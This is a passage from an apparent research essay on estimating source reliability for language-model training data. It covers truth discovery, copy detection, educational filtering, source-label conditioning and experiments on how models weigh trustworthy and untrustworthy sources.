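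A table of error rates can show more than a single reliability score. In one dataset, four dentists were better at recognizing healthy teeth on X-rays than decayed ones, while a fifth was better at recognizing decay. A study site might similarly be good at stating true rules but poor at rejecting false ones.

### Knowledge-Based Trust

Google researchers applied truth discovery to the web. Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues (2015), in *Knowledge-Based Trust*, estimated the reliability of web pages and sites, which they called accuracy. Their software had extracted 2.8 billion facts from more than two billion pages, each in three parts, such as "Barack Obama, nationality, USA". Because many facts have more than two possible answers, they gave a source with accuracy *A* a vote of

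log(*nA* / (1 − *A*)),

where *n* is the number of possible wrong answers. With ten wrong answers, a 0.7 handout has a vote of 3.15 and a 0.95 reference has 5.25, so two agreeing handouts are enough to win. The formula treats all wrong answers as equally likely, which makes an accidental match between two mistakes rare. A popular misconception breaks that assumption.

The method also separates a page's errors from those of the extraction software. In one example, four pages give Obama's nationality as American, two give it as Kenyan, and two don't mention it. Five extraction programs produce 12 results for each country, but after accounting for the programs' reliability, the model gives "USA" a probability of 0.995. For study pages, this could keep a software error, such as turning 3² into 32, from being counted as the teacher's.

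Dong and colleagues compared their trust scores with PageRank, Google's measure of a page's importance based on links. In a sample of 2,000 websites, the two were almost unrelated. They also checked 100 sites with trust scores above 0.9 by hand and judged 85 of them trustworthy. Of the other 15, 12 failed because too many of their facts were trivial, and none failed because of false facts. Only 20 of the 85 trustworthy sites had a PageRank above 0.5. Of 15 popular gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% for PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half for trust.

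The main weakness was coverage. About 74% of the pages yielded fewer than five facts, and the researchers could score only 119 million pages, about 6% of the total. The three-part format also suits birthplaces and dates much better than definitions, so a site could score highly on facts about people and still define the p-value wrongly.

### Detecting copies

Copying can make one mistake look like a consensus. Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues give the premature obituary of Steve Jobs as an example of false information that spread on the web (*Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents*).

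Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2009), in *Integrating Conflicting Data*, look for copying in shared mistakes. Two independent sources will often give the same right answer, but they seldom make the same mistake if many mistakes are possible. If each source is wrong with probability *ε* and chooses evenly among *n* wrong answers, two independent sources share a wrong answer with probability *ε*²/*n*. If one copies the other with probability *c*, this rises to

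*cε* + (1 − *c*)*ε*²/*n*.

With *ε* = 0.2, *n* = 100 and *c* = 0.8, the probability of a shared mistake is 0.0004 without copying and 0.16 with it. Each shared mistake multiplies the odds of copying by about 400, while each shared correct answer multiplies them by only 1.2. But if there are only two plausible wrong answers, a shared mistake multiplies the odds by about 8. Sharing a common misconception, such as the wrong definition of the p-value, is therefore weaker evidence of copying than sharing an odd misprint.

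The researchers tested their method on book listings from 877 online bookstores and checked the results against the covers of 100 books. A majority vote among all the stores got 71% of the author lists right. Weighting stores by estimated accuracy raised this to 79%, detecting copying without weighting by accuracy gave 83%, and doing both gave 87%. A vote among the ten most-copied stores was right only 58% of the time. In simulated data where most sources were copiers, weighting by accuracy while ignoring copying did worse than a majority vote.

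Copying is hard to detect at scale. Comparing every pair of 877 stores takes about 385,000 comparisons, but the 5.6 million websites that Google scored would take about 16 trillion. Li, Dong and colleagues (2015) report in *Scaling up Copy Detection* that looking for copies can make truth discovery 10 to 100 times slower. Google's researchers left copy detection for billions of sources as an open problem.

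### The circularity objection

Without outside checks, truth discovery relies on agreement between sources, so sources that share a misconception can look reliable. In the example of the three pages, the calculation would be the same if C were right on all four disputed questions and A and B were repeating errors from the same textbook.

*Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (Berti-Equille, 2026) shows how badly reliability estimates can fail. The study put MMLU questions to 13 agents, which were language models with various prompts and settings. Six agents using the same weak model were right 43–49% of the time, while four using a stronger model were right 76–83% of the time. A majority vote was right on 62.4% of questions, but Dawid and Skene's method was right on only 50.0%. It ranked the weak group as the most reliable and nearly always gave that group's most common answer.

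Independent errors tend to scatter, so agreement usually points to the truth. In the same study, with 13 simulated agents that erred independently, Dawid and Skene's method got 99.2% right, compared with 97.8% for a majority vote. But students who learn from the same textbook can make the same mistake without copying each other.

Another approach is to count sources with a common origin as one. When Berti-Equille divided each agent's vote by the number of agents that used the same model, accuracy rose to 71.6%. This works less well when the large group is right. Adding ten slightly altered copies of the best agent raised the majority vote's accuracy to 80.8%, while the discounted vote's accuracy stayed at about 71–72%. Berti-Equille tested two ways to tell whether the large group was right without knowing any of the correct answers, and neither worked reliably.

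Detecting copies by shared mistakes doesn't solve the problem either if the copiers are the majority. The method treats their answers as true, so it doesn't count their shared errors as mistakes.

Basing the estimates on verified claims is more promising. When Google's researchers set the starting accuracies from Freebase, a large database of facts, the average squared error of their main model's probabilities fell from 0.105 to 0.054. Freebase also supplied much of the answer key used to measure the error, so these figures may overstate the improvement.

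Later rounds may override even good starting values. Suppose earlier checks suggest a reliability of 0.6 for A and B and 0.9 for C. In the first round, C's answers to the disputed questions have an estimated 0.80 probability of being correct. Over the next three rounds this falls to 0.70, 0.53 and 0.26, because A and B agree with each other, which keeps raising their estimated reliability.

A person's verdicts on some of the questions can prevent this if they stay fixed and there are enough of them. Suppose all three pages start at 0.8 again and a person finds that C is right on one disputed question. The method still sides with A and B on the other three. If the person finds that C is right on two disputed questions, the method eventually sides with C on the remaining two. Checking the six questions on which the pages agree would not help show which page is better.

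Berti-Equille found that fixing the answers to 1–20% of the MMLU questions, chosen at random, changed accuracy on the rest by at most 0.1 percentage points. Using 20 known answers to choose the best agent worked better, giving 80.5% accuracy compared with 71.1% for the discounted vote. A small set of checked claims could similarly help a developer choose among sites on a given topic, though the developer would still need more than one source because no web page covers every subject.

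### A textbook, an expert's page and a mixed site

Authority and agreement are both misleading signs of reliability when respected textbooks share a false definition. In the sample Cassidy and colleagues examined, 20 definitions of statistical significance contained the odds-against-chance fallacy and three contained no fallacy. If every book had a reliability of 0.95 and erred independently, the log-odds rule would favour the false definition by more than a billion trillion to one. Anyone can check a definition against how the p-value is calculated, without relying on this vote. The check also gives a developer reason to trust the books with the false definition less on related topics, such as confidence intervals.

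Four independent handouts with a reliability of 0.7 will outvote an obscure page by an expert unless the expert's reliability is above about 0.97. A person would have to check more than 1,100 claims to estimate a reliability near that level to within one percentage point, and most pages contain far fewer. Knowledge-Based Trust can combine pages from the same website when each has too few facts. That helps if the expert wrote the whole site, but on a free blogging platform the expert's page would be given the average reliability of the pages it was combined with.

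A site that is good at algebra and poor at history needs a separate estimate for each subject. *Single and Multi Truth Data Fusion using Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a source's reliability can differ significantly between domains. Suppose the site is right on 95% of algebra claims and 60% of history claims, with equal numbers of each. A single estimate would put its reliability at 77.5% and give every claim a log-odds weight of 1.24. The correct weights are 2.94 for algebra and 0.41 for history, so the site would have less than half the influence it should on algebra and about three times the influence it should on history.

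Estimating a site's reliability separately for each subject requires checking more claims. With 40 checked claims, the margin of error for the whole site is about 13 percentage points. If half of those claims are about history, the margin for history alone is about 21 points, which is too wide to tell whether the site is right more than half the time on that subject.

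## Filtering, weighting and labelling sources in training

A developer with even a rough estimate of a page's reliability can leave the page out, train on it less often, correct it or label it with its source. Today's filters select web pages for their usefulness in teaching, but a page can be useful for teaching and still contain a wrong definition.

### Educational filters

The best-documented filter of this kind produced FineWeb-Edu, a subset of FineWeb. Penedo and colleagues had Llama 3 70B score 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational quality. They trained a small classifier on 410,000 of the scores, applied it to all of FineWeb, and kept pages with a rounded score of at least 3. This removed about 91% of the text and left 1.3 trillion tokens.

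The scoring prompt awards points one at a time. A page earns its third point if it is coherent and "introduces key concepts relevant to school curricula". The fourth point is for a clear style and substantial content, such as exercises with solutions, and the fifth is for detailed reasoning and "profound and thorough insights". None of the criteria mentions accuracy, though Llama might still give a lower score to a page with an obvious mistake. The chi-square handout could well earn three points, since the prompt allows a three-point page to cover concepts that are too complex for grade-school students.

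On 50,000 held-out test pages, the classifier did well at identifying those that Llama had given at least 3 points, with an F1 score of 82%. That score only measures agreement with another model's ratings, and Penedo and colleagues report no check of whether the high-scoring pages were correct.

DCLM, another large open corpus, uses a classifier to find text that resembles chosen examples. According to *AutoData*, the examples of good text came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of mostly AI-written instructions and answers, and from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where volunteers explain things in simple terms. The examples of text to avoid were ordinary web pages. Such a classifier favours plain explanations by volunteers, and many homework answers fit that description.

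The benchmark gains from educational filtering are the best argument for keeping study pages. Penedo and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens from either FineWeb or FineWeb-Edu. The FineWeb-Edu model scored 37% on MMLU and 57% on ARC, a set of school science questions, compared with 33% and 46% for the FineWeb model. These tests measure factual knowledge, so the filter probably improved that as well as general skill. But a model can gain four points on MMLU and still define the p-value wrongly. Educational filters also keep many reference articles, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from study pages.

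### Removing pages and sampling them less

Removing a page gives it a weight of zero, and sampling it less often gives it a weight between zero and one. If the training program includes page *i* with probability *wᵢ*, the expected total loss is

Σ *wᵢ* × loss*ᵢ*,

which is the same as including every page and multiplying its loss by *wᵢ*.

Take the earlier example of 100 pages, in which 5 of 65 reference pages and 25 of 35 handouts share the same mistake. If a developer can tell the handouts from the reference works, the effect of sampling the handouts less is:

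| Weight of handouts | Wrong share of the weighted text |
|---|---|
| 1 | 30% |
| 0.5 | 21% |
| 0.25 | 15% |
| 0.1 | 11% |
| 0 (removed) | 8% |

Sampling the handouts a quarter as often gives about two thirds of the reduction that removing them would, and keeps some of their correct explanations in the training text. Neither method helps with topics that only the handouts cover. On those topics, 71% of the pages are wrong however often they are sampled, so sampling them less only means that the model learns less.

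Low-value text can do harm even if it contains no errors, because it takes up space in the model's parameters. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured this with invented biographies. One eighth of the training text described people who each appeared 100 times, and the rest described people drawn from a pool of 100 million, most of whom never appeared. Models trained on this mix stored up to 20 times less information about the repeated people than models trained without the other text. The difference fell to a factor of 3 when the repeated people each appeared 300 times, and to 1.3 at 1,000 times.

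When the junk instead covered only 1,000 people, repeated many times, it did no damage. By analogy, thousands of different student mistakes could use up capacity needed for other facts, whereas a systematic error such as the wrong definition of the p-value would take up very little. Removing pages with the systematic error might therefore improve the model's answers about p-values without freeing much capacity for anything else.

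*AutoData* comes closest to testing whether counts of factual errors help in choosing training text. An AI agent wrote programs for selecting documents, and each program's selection served as training text for a small model. The score was how well that model predicted other text from the same corpus. On the documents that Gemini had annotated, the best programs beat random selection by these margins:

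| Information available to the program | Gain over random selection, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Gemini's annotations | 2.1 |
| Perplexity, or how hard the text is for a small model to predict | 1.9 |
| Length and variety of wording | 1.8 |
| Topic and format | 1.8 |
| All of the above | 1.7 |

The annotations covered false claims, reasoning steps and invalid reasoning steps, and *AutoData* did not test the count of false claims alone. The annotations' lead over perplexity, 0.2 standard deviations, is also too small to mean much. A program with all the information could have used only the annotations, so its lower score suggests that luck in the search accounts for differences of this size. Luck may also explain part of the gain over random selection, since each figure is the best result of a search. If 30 equally good programs had scores that varied as much as those of random selections,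 the best would on average score about two standard deviations above their mean.

The held-out text used to measure success came from the same corpus and contained the same kinds of errors, so learning common mistakes also improves a model's score. The larger experiments did not use the error counts. They included CORE, an average over 22 standard tests, but the gains on it were not statistically significant.

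### Correcting and rewriting

Removing the whole chi-square handout would also remove its correct explanation of expected counts. A developer could instead replace the one false sentence, or leave it in place and exclude its tokens from the loss so that the model doesn't learn to produce it. Either method requires finding the false sentence first. In a test on Japanese newspaper articles, GPT-5.4 found fewer than half of the wrong words.

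A language model can also rewrite entire pages, but varied wording makes a statement easier to learn whether or not it is true. If the model that rewrites study pages has learned the wrong definition of the p-value, its paraphrases would teach that definition more effectively than the original copies did, and it might add the error to correct pages. Rewriting can also add irrelevant details. When Llama 2 wrote 40 versions of each of Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies, these details differed between versions, and larger models then stored slightly less of the useful information.

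*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) tested removing individual false claims from fine-tuning data rather than pretraining data. The researchers had three models, each with about 7 billion parameters, write about people, the plots of books and films, and medical terms. They split the text into single claims, deleted some of them, and had another model join the rest back together. Then they fine-tuned each model on the edited version of its own writing.

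The researchers chose the claims to delete in three ways. One version deleted claims that the matching Wikipedia article did not support. Another used a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from a model's internal activity whether a claim is true. The researchers treated its predictions as a sign of what the model believes. A control version deleted claims at random. All three kept the same number of claims, because shorter answers tend to be more accurate. The researchers also fine-tuned the models on shortened Wikipedia text.

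The medical results are the most relevant, because the models had to explain what terms mean. The table gives the share of claims in the models' answers that Wikipedia supported:

| Fine-tuning text | Mistral 7B | Gemma 7B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.6% | 43.6% | 33.2% |
| Wikipedia | 56.8% | 44.1% | 48.9% |
| Model's own text, random claims deleted | 41.1% | 47.9% | 41.2% |
| Model's own text, claims without support in Wikipedia deleted | 60.9% | 54.6% | 57.9% |
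| Model's own text, claims rejected by the probe deleted | 68.8% | 60.7% | 65.1% |

Across all three subjects and models, deleting unsupported claims led to accuracy 7 to 20 percentage points higher than deleting random ones. This is good evidence that false statements in fine-tuning text make a model less accurate, and that removing them one by one helps. The improvement partly carried over between subjects. For example, fine-tuning Mistral on filtered biographies raised its score on medical terms from 34.6% to about 53%.

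The probe did best even though the text it produced was less accurate than the text checked against Wikipedia. The researchers think this is because training on unfamiliar facts, even true ones, encourages a model to make claims about things it doesn't know. But if a model already believes a study page's wrong definition of the p-value, the probe is likely to keep the error and may delete the correction. The method also needs a model that already has beliefs, so a developer couldn't use it at the start of pretraining without relying on another model's judgment.

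Fine-tuning with the probe made Llama 2's answers about medical terms more accurate but less detailed. Before fine-tuning, the model made about 68 claims per answer, of which roughly 23 had support. Afterwards, it made about 9 claims per answer, of which 6 had support, and it refused to answer 17.5% of the time. Some of the detail was lost because the researchers shortened the fine-tuning text to make the comparison fair.

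### Labelling sources

Metadata conditioning keeps every page and puts a label naming its source before the text. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) used the website's name, such as en.wikipedia.org, as the label. They left the label's tokens out of the loss, so the model learned to use labels but not to write them. They dropped the labels for the last 10% of training. Without that final stage, the model's average on ten tests fell to 50.3% when questions came without a label.

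A model trained this way might learn that a certain site often contradicts better sources, and give its statements less influence on answers to plain questions. The tests of models with 1.6 billion parameters offer only weak support for this idea:

| Training | MMLU | TruthfulQA | Average of ten tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 160 billion tokens | 36.1% | 35.2% | 55.7% |
| With source labels, 160 billion tokens | 36.3% | 38.5% | 56.7% |
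| Standard, 240 billion tokens | 37.1% | 37.8% | 56.7% |
| Standard, best 70% of pages by DCLM's classifier | 37.2% | 37.8% | 56.0% |

On average, labels improved general skill substantially, by as much as training on 50% more text did. The evidence that they improved factual accuracy is weaker. MMLU scores hardly changed. TruthfulQA scores rose by 3.3 points, but longer training and DCLM's classifier each raised them by 2.6 points without any labels. Each figure comes from a single training run, and TruthfulQA has only 817 questions, so two equally truthful models could plausibly differ by 3 points.

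The labels may have helped for reasons unrelated to the sites' reputations. When Gao and colleagues replaced each site's name with a random string, the average stayed at 56.7%. The model could still have learned from the pages that one group was more useful than another. But labels that gave only each page's topic, in two or three words, did almost as well, at 56.6%. Gao and colleagues leave open whether the model learns to favour useful groups of pages or simply organizes the text better.

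A label can also influence answers after training. The model answered 60.9% of a set of commonsense questions correctly when each question followed the address of the trivia site Fact Monster, compared with 53.6% for the address of the anonymous forum 4chan and 54.7% with no label. Invented addresses that suited a test also helped, so the model may be responding more to the kind of text an address suggests than to a site's record of accuracy.

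Later work shows that the details of the label matter. In *Beyond URLs*, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu. With either full web addresses or exact educational scores as labels, a model needed 60 billion tokens to match a standard model trained on 100 billion. Rounding the scores to whole numbers, leaving only three levels, eliminated the benefit. A reliability label with a few broad grades, such as A to E, might fail for the same reason. Using addresses and exact scores together gave no lasting advantage over using just one. None of the nine tests measured how often the models repeated false beliefs.

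Labels may also hurt when the user's question is short, as plain questions from students tend to be. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) trained models on artificial languages and found that those trained with labels were worse than those trained without them at identifying the kind of text from a short prompt, but about as good with longer prompts.

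In *MAPLE* (2026), keeping source labels on news articles gave a modest but consistent benefit on questions whose answers depend on location. *MAPLE* suggests that labels could also separate books from web text, if a question has several valid answers and the label shows which one fits. Definitional errors are different because a student who reads the wrong definition in a handout still needs the right one, so the model would have to learn which sources are reliable as well as which answer goes with each source.

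Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments with biographies show how much a label can help a model prioritise useful text. When they put a special token before every biography of a repeated person, without telling the model what it meant, the loss of stored information fell from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2 at 100 exposures, and disappeared at 300. However, the useful biographies appeared more often than the junk but were no more accurate, and a popular misconception would also seem useful if judged by frequency.

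### Learning which source to trust

In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) tested whether models can learn about truth from labels, using two sources that differed only in accuracy. They fine-tuned a model with 2.8 billion parameters on questions and answers about famous people, replacing each name with a random string. Separate statements, which they called definitions, linked each string to a person. Definitions with one tag always agreed with the answers, while those with another never did. The tags were also random strings, so the model could learn which to trust only from this pattern.

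The researchers then trained the model on new definitions, all correct, with no questions included. Afterward, it answered questions about the new people more accurately if their definitions had carried the reliable tag. It had learned to predict the text of both kinds of definition equally well, so the tag affected how much it used a definition, not how well it memorized one. The effect was small but statistically significant, and it was stronger in larger models.

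The work by Krasheninnikov and colleagues is the best evidence that training alone can teach a model to rely on one source more than another, but it used artificial data, and one result doesn't fit that conclusion. When the researchers asked the model directly whom a string stood for, it did better on definitions with a tag it had never seen than on those with the reliable tag. They could not explain why.

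In another of their experiments, the reliable tag was correct 95% of the time and the unreliable tag was wrong 95% of the time. The model relied more on the reliable source's wrong definitions than on the unreliable source's correct ones, even though the answers in its training text contradicted the wrong definitions. A model that learns to rely on textbooks in general could likewise give more weight to psychology textbooks' mistake about statistical significance. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that common misunderstandings could mislead models in this way if enough text seems to support them.

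### Unreliable sources in the prompt

Chatbots also draw on web pages that they find while answering a question. If a model could discount weak sources at that point, errors absorbed in training would matter less, because it could look up a better answer. In *The SMeL Test*, Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) examined this ability in models available that year. They had GPT-4o write documents about invented government agencies, crimes and natural disasters in the style of various sources, from *Encyclopaedia Britannica* to fan fiction. They gave each document a matching web address and told the models they tested to ignore untrustworthy sources.

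In one task, the only relevant document was untrustworthy, so the model should have declined to answer. In another, two documents contradicted each other and the model had to give the better source's answer. In a third, the model wrote a summary that was supposed to leave out anything found only in the weaker source. The failure rates were:

| Model | Fan fiction alone | *Britannica* against Reddit | *Britannica* against fan fiction | Summary of *Britannica* and fan fiction |
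|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.8% | 27.7% | 24.3% | 29.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.3% | 8.0% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| o4-mini | 96.7% | 1.5% | 2.3% | 33.5% |
| o3 | 99.8% | 1.5% | 2.8% | 48.7% |

The three models that reason before answering usually chose the better source when two conflicted. When there was no better source, they repeated the fan fiction most of the time. The models could rank the sources correctly when asked, but their answers often didn't reflect that ranking. In one case, Gemini rated a Reuters article more trustworthy than the article contradicting it, but still answered that it didn't know.

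All the models relied on Reddit more than on the other weak sources, and a homework site is more like Reddit than like fan fiction. When the models summarized *Britannica* and Reddit documents together, 57–68% of the summaries included the fact that appeared only on Reddit. The test counts this as a failure, although such a fact might be true on a real forum.

Current models are much more capable and may do better. Ahdritz and Kleiman suggest that these failures may come partly from pretraining on text without source labels, which leaves models to tell sources apart mainly by style. They propose metadata conditioning as a possible remedy but did not test it.

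### What weighting could cost

Strict filtering reduces the number of pages that contain a rare fact. If a fact appears on 200 FineWeb pages and the educational filter removes them at its average rate, about 17 remain, which could be too few for a model to learn it. Penedo and colleagues found that their filter favoured pages on education and history and reduced the share on business, law, entertainment and travel. A filter for reliability would be biased against subjects with few reference works, which would lose the most text.

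Filtering can also make a model worse at informal language. Penedo and colleagues measured how well their models predicted different kinds of text, using perplexity, which is lower when prediction is better:

| Text | Trained on FineWeb | Trained on FineWeb-Edu |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers | 32.3 | 23.4 |
| Wikipedia articles on mathematics | 12.7 | 9.9 |
| Reddit | 23.8 | 29.9 |
| Tweets in African American English | 246.9 | 575.1 |
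| Tweets in a comparison set from white users | 98.5 | 192.4 |

The filter made both kinds of tweets harder to predict, but the effect was larger for those in African American English. These figures don't measure whether the model gives worse answers to people who write that way, though that is a reasonable concern.

Weighting by authority puts plain explanations at particular risk. Penedo and colleagues prompted Llama to focus on grade-school and middle-school knowledge so that it would not favour highly technical pages, and DCLM's classifier was trained on simple explanations. Weighting pages by publisher would instead favour journals and specialist institutions. A model trained on such text might define the p-value correctly but be worse at explaining it to a beginner.

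Favouring prestigious sources can also increase the error it is meant to reduce. Suppose a corpus contains 60 student pages about statistical significance, half of them wrong, and the 25 textbook definitions that Cassidy and colleagues examined, 20 of which wrongly describe it as the odds against chance. Together, 59% of these sources are wrong. If a developer gives the textbooks three times as much weight because of their authority, the wrong share rises to 67%. Weighting sources by their checked accuracy on this topic would lower it.

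A model trained only on reliable pages might also be worse at recognizing errors. In the experiment by Krasheninnikov and colleagues, the model could learn to treat a tag as a sign of unreliability only because the definitions marked with it conflicted with other training text. If a developer removes every unreliable page, the model has no such conflicts to learn from and may later accept a student's mistaken homework as correct. No known study has measured this effect for study pages. Keeping some wrong pages, each with a label or next to a correction, might preserve these conflicts with less risk that the model learns the errors. But a filter that matches the wording of the wrong definition could also delete the corrections.
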